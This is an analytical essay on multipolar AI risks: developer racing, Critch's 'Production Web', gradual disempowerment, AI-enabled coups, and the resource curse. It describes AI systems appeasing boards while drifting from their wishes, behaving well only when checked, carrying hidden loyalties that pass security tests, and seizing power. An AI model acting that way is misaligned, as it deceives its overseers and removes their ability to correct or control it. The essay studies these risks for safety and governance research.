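MacAskill and Moorhouse call competition without coercion a major force for human progress. Competition between firms makes goods cheaper, and competition in science and culture tends to favour ideas that are true or useful. They also cite evidence that societies invest more in safety as they get richer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if competition simply eroded what people value.

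Alexander gave four reasons why competition hasn't already destroyed everything people value. Sometimes there are resources to spare, and sometimes physical limits restrain competitors, since even a ruthless employer has to let workers sleep. Firms have to please customers, and people can coordinate. AI could weaken some of these restraints. Machines don't need sleep, and MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the possibility that competition will stop serving people once economies and governments no longer need them to take part.

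Competition also removes only what doesn't help anyone compete. Curiosity and cooperation might survive because they are useful. Consciousness might survive too if every sufficiently sophisticated mind has it, but nobody knows whether every such mind does.

### When erosion would still happen

Erosion survives these replies if most of the following hold:

- The contest lasts long enough for small differences in growth to add up.
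- What people value can't be postponed, or they never get a safe time to enjoy it.
- Those who pull ahead can take what the others have, or outbid them for something they need.
- Competitors can't verify an agreement, or one of them doesn't want one.
- Giving up the thing people value really does help them compete.

A future with nothing of value would probably require all five. A future in which people waste a large part of their resources on competition would require much less, and arms races are already a small-scale example. This milder outcome therefore seems considerably more likely, though it could still be a great loss if people wasted most of the resources humanity could ever reach.

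### AI developers under pressure

Competition between AI developers is a small, early test of whether people give up something they say they value, in this case caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers racing to deploy AGI, where the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would hurt both equally.

Suppose that being the first of two developers to deploy is worth 10, and that whoever deploys creates a 10% chance of a disaster in which each developer loses 1,000. Deploying first is then worth 10 − 100 = −90, while letting the rival go first is worth −100. Each developer prefers to deploy, though both would get 0 if neither did. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the figures would be −990 and −1,000, and going first would still be better by 10, because the expected loss from the disaster is the same whichever developer deploys.

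It cancels only because each developer assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If holding back would persuade the rival to hold back too, waiting would be worth 0 and clearly better. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Their model covers the choice developers make before a race begins, whereas Tan's developers are already racing. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm or giving the loser part of the prize. He also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", won't slow the race.

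In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the reasoning in Tan's model, since a pause looks pointless if a rival will continue anyway.

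Anthropic may have changed its policy because competition weakened its commitment, or because it judged that pausing alone would let a less careful developer take the lead. A company could drop a promise to pause and still refuse to release a system it thinks is unsafe. One company's policy is also weak evidence of how other developers would act. A clearer test would be whether a developer that had paused for many months kept waiting as its rivals overtook it.

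## Could an automated economy stop serving people?

Firms that use AI face the same kind of pressure as the firms that develop it. A firm that keeps human managers may lose its customers to a rival that replaces its managers with software and becomes faster and cheaper. Each firm that automates is doing what its owners want, but some researchers worry that an economy automated this way could end up producing very little or nothing for people.

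### The Production Web

Andrew Critch, who also co-wrote *TASRA*, told the best-known story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, several companies sell "management assistants", software that studies a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. The software can do almost all of a manager's work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms make deals fastest, so those in construction, materials, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. Software and robots replace the remaining staff, who leave with generous retirement packages. Critch calls the resulting network a "production web" because it can run without outside input.

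At first people do very well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the firms stop using banks run by humans, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Competition law is little help, because it is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are better off than ever. By the time people realise that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

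Critch then changes the details, but every version ends in extinction. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate quickly enough to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom until the stricter ones relax theirs. In a fast version, automated trading organisations are building 100,000 free houses a day by the end of the first year, and they give homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation.

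Critch calls what the versions have in common a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that the outcome persists whichever person, firm or machine performs each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. The group also still arrives if the people at the front and back change places. It may be easier to stop the walk by persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere than by persuading one member. In the Production Web, the outcome persists because firms compete to produce more. If one firm keeps its human managers, another takes its customers, so making any one firm's AI safer or shutting that firm down would not change much.

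Critch doesn't think all such processes are bad, and he supports a proposal for companies to compete at supplying good regulation. He also doesn't think competition makes his story inevitable. One reader objected that nearly all versions of the story assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Real companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can turn against a company that fires everyone. Both would slow the process and could give governments time to act.

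### Where would the profits go?

Christiano had a more basic objection. A firm whose AI is aligned with its shareholders will also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it can, but it does so to make money for its shareholders, who can spend it on whatever they like. He asked at what point such a firm would use its resources against their interests. If food and oxygen were running out, an aligned AI should work as hard to secure them as it does to secure electricity. He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't simply tell the board where things were heading.

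Critch answered that the board would already have told it not to. Regular meetings keep the AI close to what the board wants, but they slow the company down. So the board tells the AI to act without them, and accepts that more of its decisions will be slightly wrong. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never manage to agree. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and thinks small losses can add up. A system that is right 99.99% of the time will almost certainly make at least one mistake in a million decisions.

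Christiano replied that an AI that keeps the board happy while drifting further from what the board really wants is a textbook case of misalignment. Alignment research has failed at its main task if an AI takes someone's property and won't return it when asked, or behaves well only when somebody can check.

They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people in a competitive economy. Christiano thinks it costs very little. He estimated that if others save 99% of their income and he saves 95%, his share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall would be nearer a third, which helps his case. Critch expected most of the loss to come from failures to cooperate. He imagined a business culture focused only on efficiency developing in one country and a rival country copying it to keep up, until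 the efficient parts of the two economies cooperate with each other better than the two countries do. Christiano couldn't see why they would, since an American manufacturer that gave its best ideas to a Chinese competitor would lose money, and competition would select against it.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and that they regulate companies over much smaller matters than human extinction. He expected these governments to act if their own AI advisers were honest enough to warn them that everyone, including their leaders, was about to die. Critch still put the chance of extinction through this kind of race to the bottom at 10% or more this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single system.

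Christiano and Shulman have the stronger argument about extinction. It is hard to see how firms could use up the oxygen unless their AI misled or ignored the owners. But Christiano and Shulman's replies are much more reassuring about shareholders and governments than about anyone else. Someone who lives on a wage and owns no shares could lose almost everything even if every firm served its owners faithfully.

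### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from firms to society as a whole. They use "alignment" more broadly than Christiano does, for how far any system, including a market or a government, gives people what they want. Their case has six claims:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments mostly produce outcomes people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
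2. People keep these systems on track by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, people will have less influence over them, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may be better than humans at earning those rewards.
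5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift far enough, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might not even be able to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has money because other people want the customer's work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States and that workers have received around 60% of the country's income for over a century. If AI did all the work, firms could keep producing and trading, but most people would lose their main source of income.

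They describe several pressures towards that point besides competition between firms. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for software. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, leaving employers with fewer skilled workers and another reason to automate.

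AI could also remove a limit on harmful cultural movements. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a movement that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them. An ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves would no longer need healthy followers, or any human followers at all. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some unrelated models could then produce the same character after a few lines of prompting. The character did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

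Governments would change for a similar reason, since they would no longer need their citizens' taxes, labour or military service.

A remedy in one system can also weaken another system. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then buy food, but they depend on the government for the money, and the government no longer depends on taxing their wages. Kulveit and colleagues say this only shifts the burden from the economy to the state. Meanwhile, companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

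The losses could be relative or absolute. If they are relative, people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. If they are absolute, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Only absolute losses threaten people's lives, and far more would have to go wrong for them to happen.

### What would happen to wages?

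Wages could rise for a long time before they fall. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a figure, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A simple model gives the same pattern.

Suppose that producing anything requires many different tasks, and that buyers spend the same amount on each. Machines can do a fraction β of the tasks, and on those tasks one machine does as much as one worker. There are 99 machines for every worker. While workers do only the tasks that machines can't, the wage is

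w = [99(1 − β) / β]^β,

and workers receive a share 1 − β of all income. The wage stops falling when it reaches 1, which is what a single machine earns. From then on, workers are just extra machines. The table sets the wage and output at 100 when machines do 40% of tasks, which gives workers roughly the share they get in the United States now.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage | Output per worker | Workers' share of income |
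|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 100 | 60% |
| 60% | 167 | 251 | 40% |
| 70% | 186 | 373 | 30% |
| 80% | 176 | 529 | 20% |
| 90% | 117 | 703 | 10% |
| 95% | 65 | 779 | 5% |
| 100% | 14 | 812 | 1% |

Wages nearly double at first because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. They then collapse as too many workers compete for too few tasks. At full automation, someone who owns an average share of the machines has about eight times their original income, while someone who owns nothing earns about a seventh of their original wage.

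Wages depend heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Doubling the number of machines raises the wage by 87% when they can do 90% of tasks, but leaves it unchanged when they can do everything. If some work always needs a person, perhaps because customers insist on one, wages could keep growing indefinitely. Scarce land would lower wages further. If landowners received a tenth of all income, a thousandfold increase in machines after full automation would halve the wage again.

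The early evidence on jobs is mixed. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Most of their employers encouraged chatbot use, and users saved about 3% of their working time on average. Yet the study found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, when chatbots could do much less than they can now.

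Using US payroll records up to the middle of 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. AI may have taken over the simpler tasks that firms used to give beginners, though employers can also cut junior hiring for other reasons.

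We can't infer much about full automation from either result. Wages in the model are still rising when machines can do two thirds of the work, so healthy wages today are weak evidence that wages won't collapse later. Job losses among beginners are also weak evidence that a collapse is coming, because earlier technologies destroyed some jobs and left plenty of others. A lasting fall in workers' share of income across many industries, with no new kinds of work to replace the old, would be much more worrying.

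### Would people still own the machines?

Even if wages fall to 1% of income, somebody will receive the other 99%. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has also written about the use of AI in coups, builds his reply on this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He thinks every human could lose power even if alignment is solved, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

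Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. People who own capital can have an AI invest it for them, so they don't need to understand the economy to keep their share. If AI systems do earn wages, firms can quickly make more of them, which should push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax them.

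Several people, including some who co-wrote the original paper, answered him in the comments under the post. One pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which were then private. A good AI adviser doesn't help someone who isn't allowed to buy the shares. Kulveit added that even an investor who wants to own a share of everything may struggle when the economy is changing very fast, because the most valuable companies may be new.

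But as another commenter replied, barriers to investing apply to AI systems at least as much as to people. People who can invest would pull ahead of those who can't, and it isn't clear why AI would pull ahead of both. The co-author suggested that AI systems inside the leading companies could copy themselves and build on their early access. The commenter still didn't see why these systems would gain influence faster than humans with the same access and the same AI help. Davidson seems right on this point. Barriers to investing make his other outcome, concentration of power among people, more likely.

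Wages also protect people in a way that investments don't, because a worker who loses their savings can still earn more. In an economy without human jobs, everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if they lose their pension. One theft, bad law or failed investment could ruin them permanently.

Property is safe only if the state protects it. Davidson asked why this would matter more in an automated economy, since people already rely on the state completely. It would matter more because today's governments also rely on people. A government that confiscated everyone's savings now would damage the economy that pays its officials and soldiers. If machines ran that economy, confiscation would do the government much less harm.

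Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone some money from taxes on AI, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year. A government could still repeal the law, but the arrangement would be safer than an annual handout because taking away something people own is usually more conspicuous than not renewing a payment.

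### Could the people in charge lose control too?

Davidson finds it hardest to believe that the people at the top would lose power. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment is solved, they can have truthful AI advisers who tell them what is coming. They have a strong incentive to prevent that loss of power, they are few enough to negotiate, and they meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

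Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large institutions work. In his view, the person nominally in charge of a state or a big company often serves it more than they control it. A government's AI would serve the government, much as a civil service does, and officials would end up approving decisions they hadn't really made. If the AI instead served one person, such as a president, it would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and he expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist that.

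Davidson asked why office-holders wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's example shows the difficulty with this second idea, which is that what an institution rewards in practice can differ from its stated purpose. If a ministry trains its AI on the decisions that got officials promoted, the AI may learn to protect the ministry. Whether that counts as misalignment depends on who the AI is supposed to serve, and defining misalignment by an operator's wishes doesn't help much when the operator is an organisation.

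A co-author of the paper described a simpler way this could happen, which doesn't require anyone to be confused about what the AI wants. A leader could knowingly accept a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI do as it pleases with everything they own. If some leaders accept, the others may have to do the same to keep up. Davidson counted this as misalignment, because the leader could have handed everything over to an AI that shared their interests. But if the less faithful AI is cheaper or more effective, a leader who chooses it could gain an advantage over the others, even though people know how to build a more faithful one.

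Davidson and Kulveit also disagreed about culture. Davidson argued that people with money decide what culture gets made, and that those who fall for harmful ideas will visibly do badly and lose influence. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want in the first place. He mentioned anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people who have very little money but influence political argument in the United States, including among the very rich. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But people also own the websites that publish clickbait, so their ownership is less reassuring than it sounds.

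Davidson then tried to build the strongest version of the story. In his version, about twenty companies and several blocs of countries compete. Their AI systems don't seek power but aren't fully aligned, and they divert more and more of what they produce to pointless projects of their own. People who use these systems get ahead of people who don't. Users prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering AI that tells users what they are losing. Governments adopt ideologies that make the loss sound noble. In the end, people get less than 1% of the value their AI produces, and the rest is wasted.

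Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. It requires an AI that is good enough not to seek power but bad enough to waste nearly everything, and that stays that way for years. He doubts the AI would stay that way, because people could set millions of AI researchers to work on improving it. He also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, so most of the work can wait. This assumes people will still be able to respond once they understand the problem, which his critics dispute.

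Whether the last few dozen people would keep control makes little difference to most of humanity. Davidson agrees that market competition and cultural change could leave nearly everyone else without power, even if no one set out to seize it. Someone with no job, no shares and no effective vote is in much the same position whether a human owner or an AI makes the decisions.

### What happened to the kings

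Both sides cited historical examples. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that the English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and became figureheads. Kulveit made the same point with Britain's tax office, HM Revenue & Customs, which descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the 13th century. The king then had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money. The office still collects taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch now has almost no say.

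One commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power gradually or peacefully. Parliament's supporters fought and beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, the American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to the others. The equivalent would be AI systems overthrowing a few governments by force and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover.

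The same commenter accepted that persuasion had played some part. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the aristocrats who read them were convinced. The court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire's opinions because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. But AI could make witty writing cheap to produce. Even if people who favour human control paid for only 1% of the world's AI-written content, their share might be as entertaining as the other 99%.

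The history supports the claim that someone can keep a title and lose the power that went with it, but it gives much less support to the claim that this can happen without conflict. Kings lost power to other people who had armies and wanted that power for themselves. A king whose soldiers and tax collectors were all aligned with him might have kept his power. The aristocrats are probably a better comparison, since they weren't overthrown but owned the wrong things when the economy changed. However, they had no adviser that could have told them to invest in cotton mills.

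### Would people resist?

People could also see what was happening and try to stop it. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios leave this out. He says that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that slows it, such as protest, new laws or a change in public opinion. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster "without meaningful opposition".

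Jedlička thinks people will respond to what they believe AI will do to them, possibly before it does anything. A healthy bank can fail if enough customers believe it is about to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause strikes, political movements or conflict before anyone builds it. He calls such a break a "social singularity". He also borrows an image from a historian of warfare, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

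The criticism of the scenario is fair overall, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and expect AI surveillance to make it less effective. Duvenaud went further, telling Wiblin that if 30% or 40% of people had no work and unlimited time to block roads, governments would restrict their freedom in order to survive. Resistance could therefore itself lead to people losing their rights. Duvenaud also expects politicians to promise to keep humans in charge and then fail, because slowing automation would leave their country behind.

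Resistance probably works best early, while people still do most of the work and have a good deal of power to change the outcome. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and much of the public's influence over governments comes from work and taxes. The early alarm Jedlička expects would therefore be more useful than later alarm, though he also warns that it could lead to serious conflict.

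### Would it be bad?

Davidson doesn't accept that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. He argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better than them in every respect that matters. He compares human control of a very complex world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He thinks refusing to hand over decisions could be a serious mistake if there is strong evidence that an AI is aligned.

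Peaceful disempowerment could also be very comfortable. Duvenaud expects the early stages to look good for the average person, with better services and cheaper goods. He concedes that people might keep a small share of the wealth forever, and he has no decisive argument that they won't. He worries about what happens after many doublings of the economy, when land or energy becomes scarce. A family might live happily on an acre that could support millions of digital minds. The rest of society could come to see this as "criminally decadent", and the family would have nothing to bargain with.

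If the digital minds really had better lives, some philosophers would call this progress. Duvenaud answers that people alive today should decide. He would find it strange if a good future required everyone now alive to lose control of it first.

Kulveit and colleagues think that losing control would be an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because people could no longer direct the world's resources toward goals they had chosen. Whether a handover causes that loss depends largely on whether people can reverse it. A shop owner who hires a manager gives up many decisions but can still dismiss the manager. If the manager also controls the bank account, the locks and the police, the owner can no longer do that and has to rely on the manager's good character.

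## Could a few people use AI to take and keep power?

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone wanting it, but a small group could also take power on purpose. Intent alignment may make this easier, because an AI that does what its controller wants will help with a coup if the controller wants one. This could be a "self-coup", in which a leader takes office legally and then removes the limits on their power.

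### Why rulers need other people

Nobody can rule a country alone. A ruler needs soldiers and police to enforce orders, officials to administer them, and workers and taxpayers to provide the money. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters, who can abandon or overthrow them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament.

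Suppose each person a plotter needs has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing the plot, independently of the others. A plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance that none of them exposes it. With 20 people the chance is 36%, and with five it is 77%. Soldiers don't decide independently, since many wait to see which side is winning, so large plots succeed more often than this, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer chances to fail.

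Obedient AI could replace each of these groups. Armed drones and robots could do the work of soldiers and police, and software could do the work of officials. If AI also did most other jobs, a strike would no longer threaten the economy, and the government could fund itself with taxes from automated companies. Automating the army and police seems more dangerous than automating the economy, because a ruler with a robot army can force people to work and pay taxes, while a ruler who gets all their money from AI companies but has a human army must still keep that army loyal.

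Unreliable AI may deter some plotters, and better alignment would remove that deterrent. A commenter on the forum post for *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argued that anyone who tried such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use humans to keep it under control. A misaligned system could then very easily take power for itself.

### Three ways to seize power

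Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could make coups easier, even in established democracies. In the first, a political or military leader replaces human staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. This could begin as ordinary modernisation, with drones taking over from soldiers and software from clerks. If the leader later refused to leave office, there might be nobody left in the chain of command who could disobey.

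The second involves hidden loyalties. Someone who controls the development of an AI system could make it secretly loyal to themselves. It would serve its official users and pass their security tests, but would later help its hidden controller seize power. If an army had bought the system, that person could control weapons they had no legal authority over. The system would be aligned with its hidden controller rather than with the army.

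In the third, a few people in a company or government get exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or breaking into computers. They use it to build up their power until they can stage a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if AI made industry grow fast enough, a leading company could build its own army instead of taking over an existing one.

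How much such a lead is worth depends on how growth behaves. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example of growth that keeps accelerating, in which an economy's size at time t is e^(t²). If one group is a single unit of time ahead of another on this path, the ratio of their sizes is

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1).

If two groups both grow as e^(t²) but one is a unit of time ahead, the leader is about 20 times as large as the follower when the follower reaches t = 1, and about 150 times as large when it reaches t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the leader would stay about 2.7 times as large. A short lead could therefore become overwhelming, but only if growth keeps accelerating and the others can't buy, copy or steal what the leader has.

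### The resource curse

Some governments already live on money that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Richard Auty coined the term "resource curse" in 1993 for the claim that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse in the long run than countries without them. The economist Paul Krugman calls the claim "familiar though controversial".

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this idea to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that powerful institutions look after people because people bring in money and can threaten the institutions' hold on power. A government that sells oil has less reason to build schools, since it doesn't need educated taxpayers. They expect AI to have the same effect on governments that now rely mainly on taxing a varied economy. In 2022, the average OECD country got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. If that share rose towards the 30% that Norway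 gets from oil, or Saudi Arabia's 75%, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

Laine made a similar argument in an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, also published as *Capital, AGI, and human ambition*. Under feudalism, lords got rich by taking as much as they could from illiterate peasants. Industrial states did better by educating people and giving them some freedom, because skilled workers and prosperous customers made the state stronger. Laine thinks AI would end this alignment of interests, and that rulers could ignore people whose work they didn't need. He doesn't expect a return to feudalism, since rulers would have no reason to exploit these people.

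Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in two ways. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, offices and army, while AI could eventually do all of that work. Oil also runs out, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries. A government with AI would have much less reason to do so.

### Oil states that look after their people

Some of the evidence goes against the resource curse and shows that oil doesn't force a ruler to neglect people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil money.

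Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, think the difference depends on what rulers fear. Rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt, as in Oman and most of the other Gulf monarchies, built welfare states to prevent one. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler with AI could detect nearly every plot and defeat an uprising with drones. If they are right, Oman's example is not very reassuring, because people under such a ruler could no longer make the threat of revolt that led Oman's ruler to be generous.

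Norway is a better counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country is still a democracy. But Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with competent officials and little corruption, before anyone found oil there. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

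Norway's experience therefore suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't depend on citizens, if the institutions come first. But we can't infer from this that they would survive full automation. Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and like every oil state so far, it needs human soldiers, judges and tax inspectors, who can refuse an order. Laine also notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in liberal democracies, so most people would start without Norway's main protection.

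A ruler who didn't need people might still be generous to them, because it could take only a tiny share of the ruler's wealth. Laine calculates that if American billionaires became about 70,000 times richer in real terms, 1% of their wealth could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That makes mass poverty under a rich autocracy less likely, but people would depend on the goodwill of a ruler they couldn't remove.

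### What could stop them

Competition between AI developers makes it harder for any one of them to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first country to build AGI could overpower the rest. If it couldn't, the other countries could resist together and perhaps catch up. This is a good reason to doubt that one group would soon rule the world, but a weaker reason to doubt that a coup could succeed within one country, where the plotters would only need to overpower their fellow citizens.

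Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments guard against hidden loyalties by buying AI for critical systems from several independent companies, so that no single developer could secretly control all of those systems. They also want auditors to check systems for hidden loyalties, and developers to share their strongest capabilities with several institutions.

Governments could also divide command by having an army's software require approval from several offices before the army uses force inside the country. Laine is unsure whether automated armies will make coups easier, because fewer people have to go along with an order, but software can enforce limits more strictly than custom does. Those limits help only if the leader can't change the software, since a leader who can change it could use the same strict control to enforce their own orders.

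Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, as human soldiers are supposed to do. This goes beyond intent alignment, because the AI would sometimes have to act against its commander's wishes. This training could be more reliable than human conscience, since every copy of a well-trained model might refuse. But if the training doesn't work, the copies are likely to fail together, and the whole army may obey. The army may also obey if the leader can replace the model. A leader attempting a self-coup would probably also claim to be acting lawfully, for instance by invoking emergency powers, so the AI would have to judge a disputed question of constitutional law.

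Citizens could also use AI to uncover plots, check official claims and organise protests. Laine allows that cheap drones might let a small force defeat an established army, but that force could just as easily be another group of would-be dictators. Citizens also can't do much with AI that runs in data centres the government can switch off. Their AI is probably most useful before a coup, while courts, voters and a free press can still act on what it finds.

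### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the US military and Anthropic tested some of these protections in 2026. The military had come to rely on Anthropic's Claude, which was then the only AI cleared to handle classified information, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. It used Claude mostly to sort intelligence, but also in operational planning, cyber operations, and the January capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

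The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the government can already buy people's browsing history and location records without a warrant, as Tom's Hardware's *Claude won't be allowed to engage in mass surveillance* reported in February. AI can combine these scattered records into a profile of each person. In the past, a government would have needed a huge staff to do this for a whole population, and some of them might have objected or talked to the press.

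The Pentagon threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government force companies to give its needs priority. It then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which restricted it from some military contracts. In August a federal judge found that this was unlawful retaliation, writing that national security "is not a blank check" for punishing critics (TechRadar, *'Illegal and baseless'*). But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

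The Pentagon argued that a private company shouldn't dictate how the military conducts its operations, which is a reasonable objection because voters can't remove a company's executives. Although the Pentagon was not planning a coup, the case shows that a developer's refusal may not do much to constrain a government. Anthropic offered to help the military move to another supplier, and BGR reported that rival companies were pushing to replace it. Having several independent suppliers protects a government from one disloyal developer, but it also makes it easier for the government to find a supplier that will agree to its terms.

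A law would bind all AI companies. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress had failed to set legal limits and had left people's privacy to the "whims of private companies". Even a good law needs somebody to enforce it, so it would be safer to pass one while the police and the army are still mostly people.

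Companies can also loosen the limits they set for themselves. OpenAI's original structure was meant to pass profits above a certain level to the world if AGI came to dominate the economy. *The Intelligence Curse* noted that the company was already changing this structure to remove limits on the profits it could keep. This change is evidence about who might receive the wealth from AI, but much weaker evidence that anyone would use it to seize power.

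### How long could such a regime last?

Dictatorships usually have to survive disloyal generals, popular revolts, foreign enemies and the death of the dictator. AI could help with all four. Automated forces don't need a general who might want to take over. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect surveillance, and perhaps accurate lie detection, to make dissenters easier to find. They also compare AI to a constitution or scripture, which can last for centuries partly because people can copy it unchanged. Exact copies of a loyal AI could keep enforcing the dictator's instructions after the dictator died.

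Foreign enemies would be harder to deal with. A dictatorship that controlled only one country would still face rivals with their own AI, and might fall behind or lose a war. It would last much longer if it ruled the world or had a firm agreement with the other powers. It would also need to avoid splits within the ruling group. Two heirs who both had access to the loyal systems could fight over what the founder's instructions meant, and making the systems perfectly obedient wouldn't settle which heir they should obey.

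A commenter on Laine's essay objected that Roman emperors, medieval lords and Gilded Age industrialists all thought their position was permanent, and that new technology kept proving such people wrong. This is a good reason to distrust any claim that a particular regime would last forever. But those rulers couldn't control who developed new technology, and they all needed other people to fight and work for them. A world government with automated police and control over all advanced research would have neither weakness. It would be much harder to establish than a dictatorship in one country, but people living under it would have far fewer ways to end it.

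## Could AI change people's values for the worse?

A regime that could make people share its goals would have less need for drones and surveillance. But AI could also change people's values without any regime intending it, through products that people choose and enjoy. Value drift is a change over time in the values of people or AI systems that they would reject on reflection. Unlike value erosion, value drift changes the values themselves.

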